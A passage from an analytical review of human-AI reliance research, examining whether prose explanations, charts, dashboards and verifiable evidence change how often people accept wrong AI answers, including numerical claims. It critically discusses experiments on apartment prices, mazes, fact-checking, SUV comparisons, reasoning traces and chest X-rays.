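The best evidence on numerical claims comes from experiments with apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most of them had help from a machine learning model, which was a simple formula and nothing like a chatbot. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the figures from which the model calculated it, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. (They also read a short description of the model in plain English beforehand, so their version was not entirely free of prose.)

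A formula like this misprices unusual apartments. The researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. They wanted to know whether people who could see the $350,000-per-bathroom figure would be better at noticing the problem.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's figures stayed closer to its inflated apartment price than those who saw only the prediction. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple formula with two factors followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a model with eight. The extra figures therefore made people less likely to correct a large mistake, while their reliance on good predictions stayed about the same. The experiment measured distance from the predicted price rather than an acceptance rate, but the result amounts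 to people distinguishing less well between good and bad predictions, an effect the experiments on prose had trouble establishing.

The prediction also had an effect by itself. On the three-bathroom apartment and another unusual one, everyone who had the model gave higher estimates than a comparison group without it. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people start from a number they are shown and don't adjust far enough from it. The second apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so its selling price was known. People without the model came closer to that price. On ordinary apartments, the model made people's estimates more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

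A second experiment with 750 people used prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants, and got much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before learning there was a model. This time, people who saw the model's figures corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. Some participants saw the predictions labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model", which made no detectable difference to how far they moved their estimates toward the predictions. The predictions' influence apparently didn't depend on people thinking they came from a machine.

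Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the apartment, and that guessing first had made them look at it properly. They tested this on 800 people in their fourth experiment. Half saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's figures again did worse on two unusual apartments than those who didn't. With it, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

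This fits with distraction, but the model's figures could also have served as reasons. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 has an explanation for the high price, even without a sentence spelling it out. The warning doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who saw it were also told to take the unusual layout into account, which strongly hints that the prediction might be off. Either way, people found it harder to correct the wrong prediction when they also saw the model's correct figures.

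### Dashboards full of irrelevant detail

Designers of AI systems often show users far more than two or eight figures. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, by Wall, Matzen and colleagues, uses the term "trust junk" for visual material that increases trust in an AI system without any meaningful connection to how it works. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested the idea with a model too discriminatory to deserve trust.

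The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It ignored grades and test scores, and predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, but the model's accuracy sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know that.

Each of the 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. All saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates with their actual exam results. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed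 that the model used only race and gender.

Participants with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also rated their trust in the model at 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 participants noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

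The accuracy statistics alone don't seem to have made people agree with the model more often, since the difference appeared only when the charts and similar candidates were also shown. But the statistics may have affected what people thought of the model. The group with the least information rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 out of 7, and both other groups rated it 4.8.

Correll and colleagues also report more overreliance with the full dashboard (89.3% "of errors" against 75.3%). These percentages could be either the share of the model's errors that people followed or the share of people's errors that came from following the model, so we can't use them to calculate a discrimination score.

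The extra material was relevant to whether the candidate would pass, even though it was irrelevant to how the model worked. If three people with similar grades all passed, that is a reason to expect this candidate to pass too, and the model predicted a pass for most candidates. Some of the additional agreement may therefore have been sensible. The groups were also small, with 27 or 28 people each, and the judgement was pass or fail rather than a number. The experiment suggests that a busy display can make a bad AI model look better, but it can't show that the same display would make people accept a false figure.

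### Whether trivial graphs persuade

The best-known claim about charts comes from research that did not involve AI. In 2014, Tal and Wansink of Cornell University reported that a very simple bar chart made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Participants read that a new medication had reduced the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw the two percentages as a bar chart. When asked whether the drug really reduced illness, 28 of the 29 people who saw the chart said yes, compared with 21 of the 31 who had only the text. Cornell publicised the chart group's result as 96.6% in Newswise's *Blinded by Non-Science*. The participants were judging a claim based on the two percentages, not the percentages themselves.

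In a second experiment with 56 people, the text-only version gave the numbers twice, as the chart version did, and the chart still increased belief. A third experiment found a similar effect for a chemical formula. The effect was strongest among people who already believed strongly in science, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Just Seeing Charts And Graphs Makes Drug Claims More Credible* (2014). Tal later argued in The Jury Expert's *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (2015) that the graphs added no information to the text and were simple enough for almost anyone to understand. He and Wansink concluded that charts persuade people because they look scientific.

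Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, suggest another explanation. A chart might help people see how large the difference between 87% and 47% is, in which case they would be right to find the drug more convincing. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking participants about half an hour later for the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, but a person can remember a number without having understood it.

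Dragicevic and Jansen therefore repeated the experiments with a better test of understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who were all going to catch a cold and estimate how many would still catch it if they took the drug. With the figures from the first experiment, the best answer is 11, because 47 is about 54% of 87.

They ran four replications with 623 people in total and never found that the chart made the drug more believable. In the first, 87% of people who saw the chart believed that the drug worked, compared with 90% of those who didn't. The second and third also showed no evidence that the chart persuaded people. In the fourth, which used only Americans, as Tal and Wansink's second experiment had, people who saw the chart believed in the drug less. The chart did help people understand the numbers in the first replication, cutting their average error by about a third.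 The text there spelled the numbers out as words, which may have made them harder to take in. In the other three, where the text-only version also gave the numbers as numerals, any improvement was too small to detect.

When Dragicevic and Jansen combined all four, the chart seemed to have a small positive effect on understanding and, if anything, a negative effect on belief. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an online catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study and records theirs as a failure.

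The two sets of results differ most for people who had no chart. In Tal and Wansink's first experiment, 68% of these people believed in the drug, compared with 90% in the replication. In their second experiment, belief without a chart averaged 4.7 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 when Dragicevic and Jansen repeated it. The first experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so the original finding could have come from an unusually sceptical no-chart group. Dragicevic and Jansen don't claim to know the reason, and they accept that charts might persuade under more specific conditions. They also cite other studies in which scientific-looking details did impress people, including one where nonsense mathematics led people to rate research abstracts more highly.

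The replications are good evidence against the idea that any chart makes a claim more believable, but they didn't test whether numbers persuade, because every participant read the numbers. Dragicevic and Jansen later wrote to a few people who had read only the text and had rated the drug as effective, although they doubted that a company could develop one like it. Six of the eight who replied said the numbers suggested that the drug was effective.

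## The case that ease of checking matters more than form

The third view is that ease of checking is what matters, so prose, tables and charts help people only where they make an error easier to find. The students with the faulty calculator could have caught the wrong subtraction by looking at its last digit, but nobody could have worked out a New York apartment's sale price from its size and number of bathrooms.

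Suppose the chatbot in the rent example had averaged the rents of twelve flats. With a table of the twelve rents, the tenant could recalculate the average in a minute or two. The tenant couldn't do that with the table of yearly averages, although it looks much the same, or with the paragraph about students and heating bills. A paragraph could also help the tenant check the number if it said which page of the town's rent survey to look at.

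### When checking is worth the effort

A person who gets a figure from an AI system can accept it or spend some effort checking it. Checking pays when

d × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. (The rule leaves out the risk that a check leads someone to reject a right answer.)

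Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, a wrong answer costs €50, and a check catches 60% of errors but takes €1 worth of effort. A check then saves 0.6 × 0.1 × €50 = €3 on average, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves until it is wrong one time in a hundred, the same check saves only 30 cents on average and still takes €1 worth of effort. It is then sensible for a person to stop checking, but every remaining error will get through.

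| AI's error rate | Average saving per check | Worth checking? | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3.00 | Yes | 100 | 40 |
| 4% | €1.20 | Yes | 40 | 16 |
| 3% | €0.90 | No | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | €0.30 | No | 10 | 10 |

With these numbers, checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 3.3%. If the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, people therefore stop checking, and the number of errors they accept rises from 16 to 30. They are still better off, because their total cost falls from €1,800 (for 1,000 checks and 16 accepted errors) to €1,500 (for 30 accepted errors). But if someone else bears the loss, such as a doctor's patient or a journalist's readers, the person deciding whether to check may set L too low.

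An explanation can change this decision by making a check cheaper or more likely to succeed. If the list of twelve rents cuts the cost of checking from €1 to 20 cents, checking is worthwhile again even when the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred.

### Where the idea came from

Research on automation bias had already pointed to the difficulty of checking. Many researchers attributed the bias to multitasking, as when Skitka's students steered while watching their gauges. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments and also found the bias in people with only one task. These people were typically making a diagnosis, and the aid's advice was hard to verify.

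The review is a weak test of the idea, because diagnosis differs from monitoring gauges in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. In a later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, people acted on incorrect computer alerts about medication and missed errors that the system hadn't flagged, but making the task more complex had no effect on either kind of mistake. A more complex task doesn't necessarily make each alert harder to check, so this result doesn't rule out the idea.

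### Mazes that are hard to solve but easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked why many experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. They suspected that checking the explanations had taken about as much work as answering the questions. Guessing the calories in each ingredient of a meal, for example, is no easier than guessing the calories in the meal.

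Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes rather than numerical claims. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The highlighted path made no detectable difference in either size, but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50), where following the path took much less effort than solving the maze alone.

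In the second study, a new group saw the AI's path as written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found no difference between the written directions and no explanation at all. The directions and the highlighting gave the same path, so form did matter here, apparently because the directions were much harder to check. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two forms. They recruited the written group separately and compared it with people from the first study.

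They also tried making errors obvious by turning the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. A real system could rarely do the same, because it would have to locate its own errors.

In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly than when they earned one cent. LaCour's gift cards had no such effect, perhaps because only the best performers could win one.

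In the last study, people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and accepting less pay to get an explanation as well. They gave up about two cents more per maze for a highlighted path than for written directions. This suggests that people notice how much work an explanation saves them and place some value on saving it.

These studies are good evidence that the effort of checking affects overreliance, but weaker evidence that it matters more than persuasion, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that might increase trust. The AI had no name or personality, and a list of turns lacks the appeal of a fluent paragraph. Mazes also have a definite answer that anyone can recognise, unlike many questions people ask chatbots.

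### Explanations that work like proofs

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached the answer is largely irrelevant to a single decision.

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. When explanations are this easy to check, even a poor AI is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can recognise every right answer from the AI and otherwise works alone, their accuracy rises to 82%.

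The same form of explanation can make one answer easy to check but not another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, the reader can see that the answer is right. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words of praise, the reader learns little about whether the answer is right, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

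Some explanations let people check an answer only partly. A path that goes through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is wrong, but there may still be another way to the exit. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one doesn't show that the other two are further away. Numerical claims can have the same problem. If a chatbot's answer is that the cheapest flat in town costs €700 a month, a link to that flat confirms the price but doesn't rule out a cheaper one. A forecast of next year's rent is even harder to check, since nothing the chatbot shows today can prove it right.

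Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations allowed verification in only five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The apartment price task from Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments was among the remaining 21. The list summarizes their theory well, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public.

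They also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge people by whether they rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By that standard, and by the decision rule, a high acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't by itself show poor judgement, though it still measures how many errors get through.

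### Fact-checking with the evidence to hand

If checking matters most, explanations should make little difference to people who have the evidence in front of them. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, came close to testing this. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI rated each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two excerpts of evidence in the same window, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

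One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which described how parts of the evidence raised or lowered its certainty. The third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| What accompanied the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Participants who opened all the evidence |
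|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Participants found the explanations more useful than the bare sentence, and they relied on explanations more often when the AI was right. But they most often said they had based their decisions on evidence, and all but three of the 208 opened some.

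The errors were easy to find. The AI judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, although one of the excerpts included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags". It also judged it true that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who didn't wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020, although its explanation quoted evidence that he was "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". A careful reader could have found the Ronaldo error without opening a source. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations based on quotes from the evidence may make flawed reasoning easier to notice.

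Only two of the eight claims stated a figure: that 86% of Americans and 82% of gun owners support background checks for all gun buyers, and that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. The AI was right about both, so the experiment can't show how often people accept a wrong verdict on a stated figure. A third claim, that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, depended on comparing percentages, and the AI wrongly called it false. The published acceptance rates combine this claim with others.

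Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in an excerpt as a sign that its source was reliable. Evidence meant for checking an answer can therefore be persuasive in itself.

### Testing the prediction

If this view is right, form should have little effect where checking is easy and a large effect where it is impossible, since people who can't check have only their own beliefs and the look of the answer to go on. The results from the fact-checking experiment and the easy mazes fit the first half of this prediction. But everyone in the fact-checking experiment had access to the evidence, and without a group that had none, we can't tell whether that access is why the explanations had so little effect.

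Evidence for the second half of this view is mixed. Danry's participants had no sources to check. Explanations of wrong verdicts swayed them on headlines but had no detectable effect on trivia. In Kim's experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers more when sources were provided than when they weren't, which is the opposite of what the view predicts. But few participants clicked on the sources, so checking may not have felt easy to them.

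In the calculator experiment, most students accepted the wrong subtraction even though checking it took almost no effort. The decision rule can explain this, because people who believe calculators are never wrong put p near zero and have no reason to check. But if researchers can always assume a low p after the fact, no result could count against the rule. They need to measure what people believe about the error rate, or change one part of the rule and keep the rest the same, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with the bonus.

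None of these experiments directly tested whether ease of checking matters more than form. A direct test would show people the same false figure by itself, in a table and in a paragraph, and let only half of them look up the source.

### Whether prose makes people want to check less

The rival reading is that persuasive prose makes checking seem unnecessary. In terms of the rule, fluent prose lowers the reader's estimate of p without changing the cost of checking. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that a bare figure is wrong. With the other values from the first example, a check saves €1.50 on average and is worth its €1 cost. If a well-written paragraph lowers the tenant's estimate to 2.5%, the expected saving falls to 75 cents and the tenant doesn't check, even though the figure is as likely to be wrong as before.

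In the fact-checking experiment, people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. Warren and colleagues think the explanations often told people enough to decide. Another possibility is that the explanations only made people feel they knew enough. If that feeling had led to more errors, people with explanations should have used more of the wrong verdicts. There was no detectable increase, although with about 70 people per group, a small one could have been missed. These explanations also quoted the evidence, which a chatbot's paragraph may not do.

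Kim's explanations often gave readers less to check the answer with. They also left people who had accepted a wrong answer less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which better fits the view that form matters more. Research on doctors points the same way. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Because the study compared using the AI with using no AI, the AI's prose may not have caused these effects.

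Even a short alert can reduce checking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), people prescribed medication with and without computer alerts, judging whether prescriptions were safe rather than whether a stated figure was right. Fewer looked up the relevant drug information when the alert system gave incorrect advice than when they had no system, and participants who spent a smaller share of their time on that information made more errors.

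## Comparisons of prose with charts, sources and bare answers

None of the experiments described here showed the same false figure to some people in a paragraph and to others in a table, although such an experiment may exist. The experiment closest to the rent example used numbers but gave its two groups different information. The fairest comparison of text and charts kept the information the same, but asked people to predict which students would drop out of university.

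### A chatbot's answers and search results

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans, recruited online, to imagine running a city delivery service and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so the right choice depended on four measurements and two divisions. Some participants used a search engine that returned links with short descriptions. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in prose and had instructions to show its work.

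GPT-3.5 was usually right about the first four pairs. The last pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose this car because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, when the question was about the space with the seats folded down.

For example, suppose an SUV is 190 inches long and holds 90 cubic feet with the seats down but only 47 with them up. (These numbers are invented.) With the seats-down figure, its ratio of cargo space to length is 90 / 190 = 0.47, which is higher than the 0.35 of a rival that holds 63 cubic feet and is 180 inches long. With the seats-up figure, the SUV's ratio is only 0.25, lower than the rival's. As with the grains of rice in Kim's study, checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

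| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Of the 51 people who used GPT-3.5, 27 got a wrong answer from it about the last pair, and all 27 chose the wrong SUV. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right SUV. The acceptance rate on this question was therefore 100% for both right and wrong answers, and discrimination was zero.

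The people who chose correctly had never seen the error. Among those who asked a single question, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the researchers' wording, while most who got a right answer had rephrased it. All 11 people who made four or more queries got right answers, apparently because simpler questions were less likely to trigger the mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check a particular car or measurement. The two groups rated their tools as similarly reliable.

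The two groups saw different information, so the gap between 93% and 47% is not the effect of prose. The search engine often led people to web pages that already compared the two cars, so most people who used it probably never saw the false cargo figure. To isolate the effect of form, the researchers would have needed a web page whose table listed the seats-up figure as the seats-down one. We don't know how many people would have noticed the error in such a table.

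Unlike the GPT-3.5 group, the search group also had sources to look at. Some participants who rated the tool as less reliable complained about the lack of sources. The difference between the groups is therefore at least as consistent with the view that checking matters most as with the view that prose persuades.

The researchers paid everyone a flat fee, and they acknowledge that some participants may have made little effort or thought their job was to pass on the tool's answer. The experiment took place in spring 2023 and used GPT-3.5, then the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers, so the 47% doesn't indicate how often a current chatbot would mislead people about SUVs. How people respond to a wrong answer depends less on the model's age, although years of using chatbots may have made some people more careful.

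### The same words with coloured numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave all 120 participants a tool that answered in prose and varied only how it highlighted measurements. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the piece containing it had a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't make these probabilities available for GPT-3.5.

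Each participant chose one SUV from each of three pairs, and the tool was again likely to get the last pair wrong. Of the people who saw plain text, 26% chose the right SUV. The share was 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green highlights.

The highlights worked mainly by getting people to ask again. In the plain group, 19 people began both the second and the third choice by asking the tool to compare the two cars on the full ratio, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question in either case. In the groups with highlights, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up on the second choice, where the answer was right. On the third choice, 15 of 31 did, so about half saw the warning colours and didn't ask again.

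Asking again was more useful in this experiment than it usually is. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so asking a second time could produce the right figures. A tenant who asks a chatbot about rents twice may get the same wrong figure both times. The researchers also chose a question on which low probability and error were likely to coincide, and they may not coincide in real systems.

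Even so, this experiment is better evidence about form than the first one, because people who typed the same question got the same false number in the same sentence. The colour alone roughly doubled the share who made the right choice. But reliability ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for plain text, 3.8 with red highlights and 4.0 with both colours.

### Bare answers, reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

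In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave none of their participants sources. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily work out the answer themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay.

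There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second saw the answer and R1's reasoning trace, the intermediate text the model produced before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots show. The fourth and fifth saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the fifth group's gave arguments for and against it.

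| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's abstract calls traces and supporting explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says that only arguments on both sides made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates don't support either claim. People who saw any kind of explanation told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw only the answer, and traces worked as well as arguments on both sides. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about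 the same number of wrong ones. Only the supporting explanation clearly raised acceptance of wrong answers, and it raised acceptance of right answers by more than three times as much.

A second table in the paper gives slightly different numbers but leads to the same conclusion. Because half the answers were right, the acceptance rate for wrong answers can be worked out from the overall accuracy of people's judgements:

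wrong answers accepted = 100 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For bare answers, this comes to 100 + 60.9 − 2 × 53.8 = 53.3%. The other rates are 58.4% with a supporting explanation, 55.2% with a trace, 52.2% with a summary and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. By this calculation, discrimination was 7.6 points in the bare-answer group and 20.8 points in each of the groups shown a trace or arguments on both sides.

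Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased it, but in their results false trust was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the supporting explanation and 41.9% for the trace. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for bare answers to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

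None of these differences is very reliable. The results include no significance tests, and each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement had been independent, two groups would need to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The largest difference from the bare group was about 7 points, for arguments on both sides. The gains in discrimination are larger, but so is their margin of error, at about 19 points. The experiment seems to provide no good evidence that explanations made people worse at this task, and some weak evidence that they helped.

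Participants found the supporting explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They found the trace helpful only 56.5% of the time. They accepted the answer in 86.7% of cases when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged the answer correctly more often when they didn't (66.7% versus 55.8%). A trace that looked bad apparently gave people a good reason to doubt the answer, which a tidier explanation would have hidden.

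The arguments against an answer could be rather generic. In one problem, the AI correctly gave an integral as π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47. The case against it listed possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in the answer. This kind of text may make people more cautious, but people who saw it also accepted more right answers than those shown bare answers, which caution alone wouldn't produce.

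Some of the claims were numerical, since the exam includes questions answered with a whole number or a decimal, as well as multiple-choice questions like the one about the integral. The published rates combine all question types. The experiment had no table or chart, so it compares answers with and without prose, and one kind of prose with another.

### The same information as text and as a bar chart

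*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), compares prose with a chart. Participants read data about 15 university students, including grades, credits and tuition debt, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

The explanations showed how much each fact about the student contributed to the AI's prediction. One group read this as text, another saw it as a bar chart, and a third saw it as red and green highlighting on the data table. A fourth group got no explanation. The analysis covers 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group.

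When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, they switched to its prediction 42.9% of the time on average. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect. (The paper describes these as how many times "as likely" people were to switch, but they are odds ratios. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 raises that to about 81%, and one of 4.9 raises it to about 77%.)

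On these figures, a chart is nearly as persuasive as text containing the same information. But the estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.0 to 21.7 for text and 1.2 to 20.7 for charts. Spillner and colleagues report no direct test of the difference, so either format could be more persuasive.

The researchers also used different AIs in the two rounds of data collection, which complicates the comparison with no explanation. In the first round, participants saw either no explanation or highlighting, and the researchers had decided the AI's predictions in advance. In the second, participants saw text or a bar chart, and the predictions came from a real statistical model that the researchers had deliberately weakened. The two AIs had the same accuracy but may have been wrong about different students, so some of the apparent effect of text and charts could come from the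 change of AI. Text and charts were in the same round, so the comparison between them is sounder than the comparison of either with no explanation.

People did discriminate to some extent. They switched to the AI's prediction 48% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 34% of the time when it was the other way round. Which form misled people most seems to have depended on whether they had used AI before:

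- With text, people without AI experience switched to right predictions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two.
- With text, people who had AI experience switched to right predictions 51.1% of the time and to wrong ones 36.9% of the time.
- With bar charts, people who had AI experience switched to wrong predictions more often than to right ones, 59.0% against 53.0%.

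The researchers got these percentages by splitting already small groups several ways, and they present them as a description of their data rather than a test. Text was more misleading for newcomers and charts for people who had used AI, so if the pattern is real, neither form is safer for everyone.

It is also unclear how much of the explanations people took in. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it. This was the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and there was little reason to read on. But across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's prediction and explanation 44.8% of the time. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether the presence of an explanation influences people more than its content, much as a reader may notice that a chatbot has cited a source but not open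 it.

No one in this study had to accept or reject a figure. The predictions were that a student would graduate or drop out.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Heat maps did better than written explanations in *Fool Me Once*, the experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays. Each participant saw 20 images with only an AI diagnosis, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map that marked the areas the diagnosis was based on, and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

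When the AI was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less often than with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was relatively poor, participants were right 6.6 points more often with text than with a heat map, because they agreed with the AI anyway. Over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions.

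People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it came with text and 63.8% on average in the other versions, which fits the case against fluent prose. But when the AI was wrong, the paper reports no significant difference between text and a bare diagnosis unless the comparison is limited to the better explanations. The strongest result is the difference between text and pictures.

On average, participants still ranked text first of the four versions and the heat map last, behind no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made all the diagnoses.

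The text and the heat maps contained different information, so it's hard to attribute the difference in their effects to form. A written explanation could describe how severe and how certain a finding was, while a heat map could show only where it was. A heat map also lies on top of the X-ray, so a doctor can see at once if it marks the wrong part of the lung. The highlighted paths in Vasconcelos's maze studies had the same advantage over written directions. Spillner's bar charts didn't, because people can't tell from a student's grades whether the AI weighted them correctly. A picture may therefore help people catch errors when they can compare it directly with the evidence, but otherwise have much the same effect as text.

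Text and heat maps together gave the best results, but only when a good explanation accompanied a correct diagnosis or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. In those cases, participants were right 6.3 percentage points more often with the combination than with no explanation. None of the diagnoses was a numerical claim.

### Explanations and probabilities

An AI system can also give the probability that its answer is right instead of explaining the answer in prose. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on logic problems from the American law school admission test and on visual puzzles, where people work out which shape is missing from a patterned grid. Neither task involves numerical claims.

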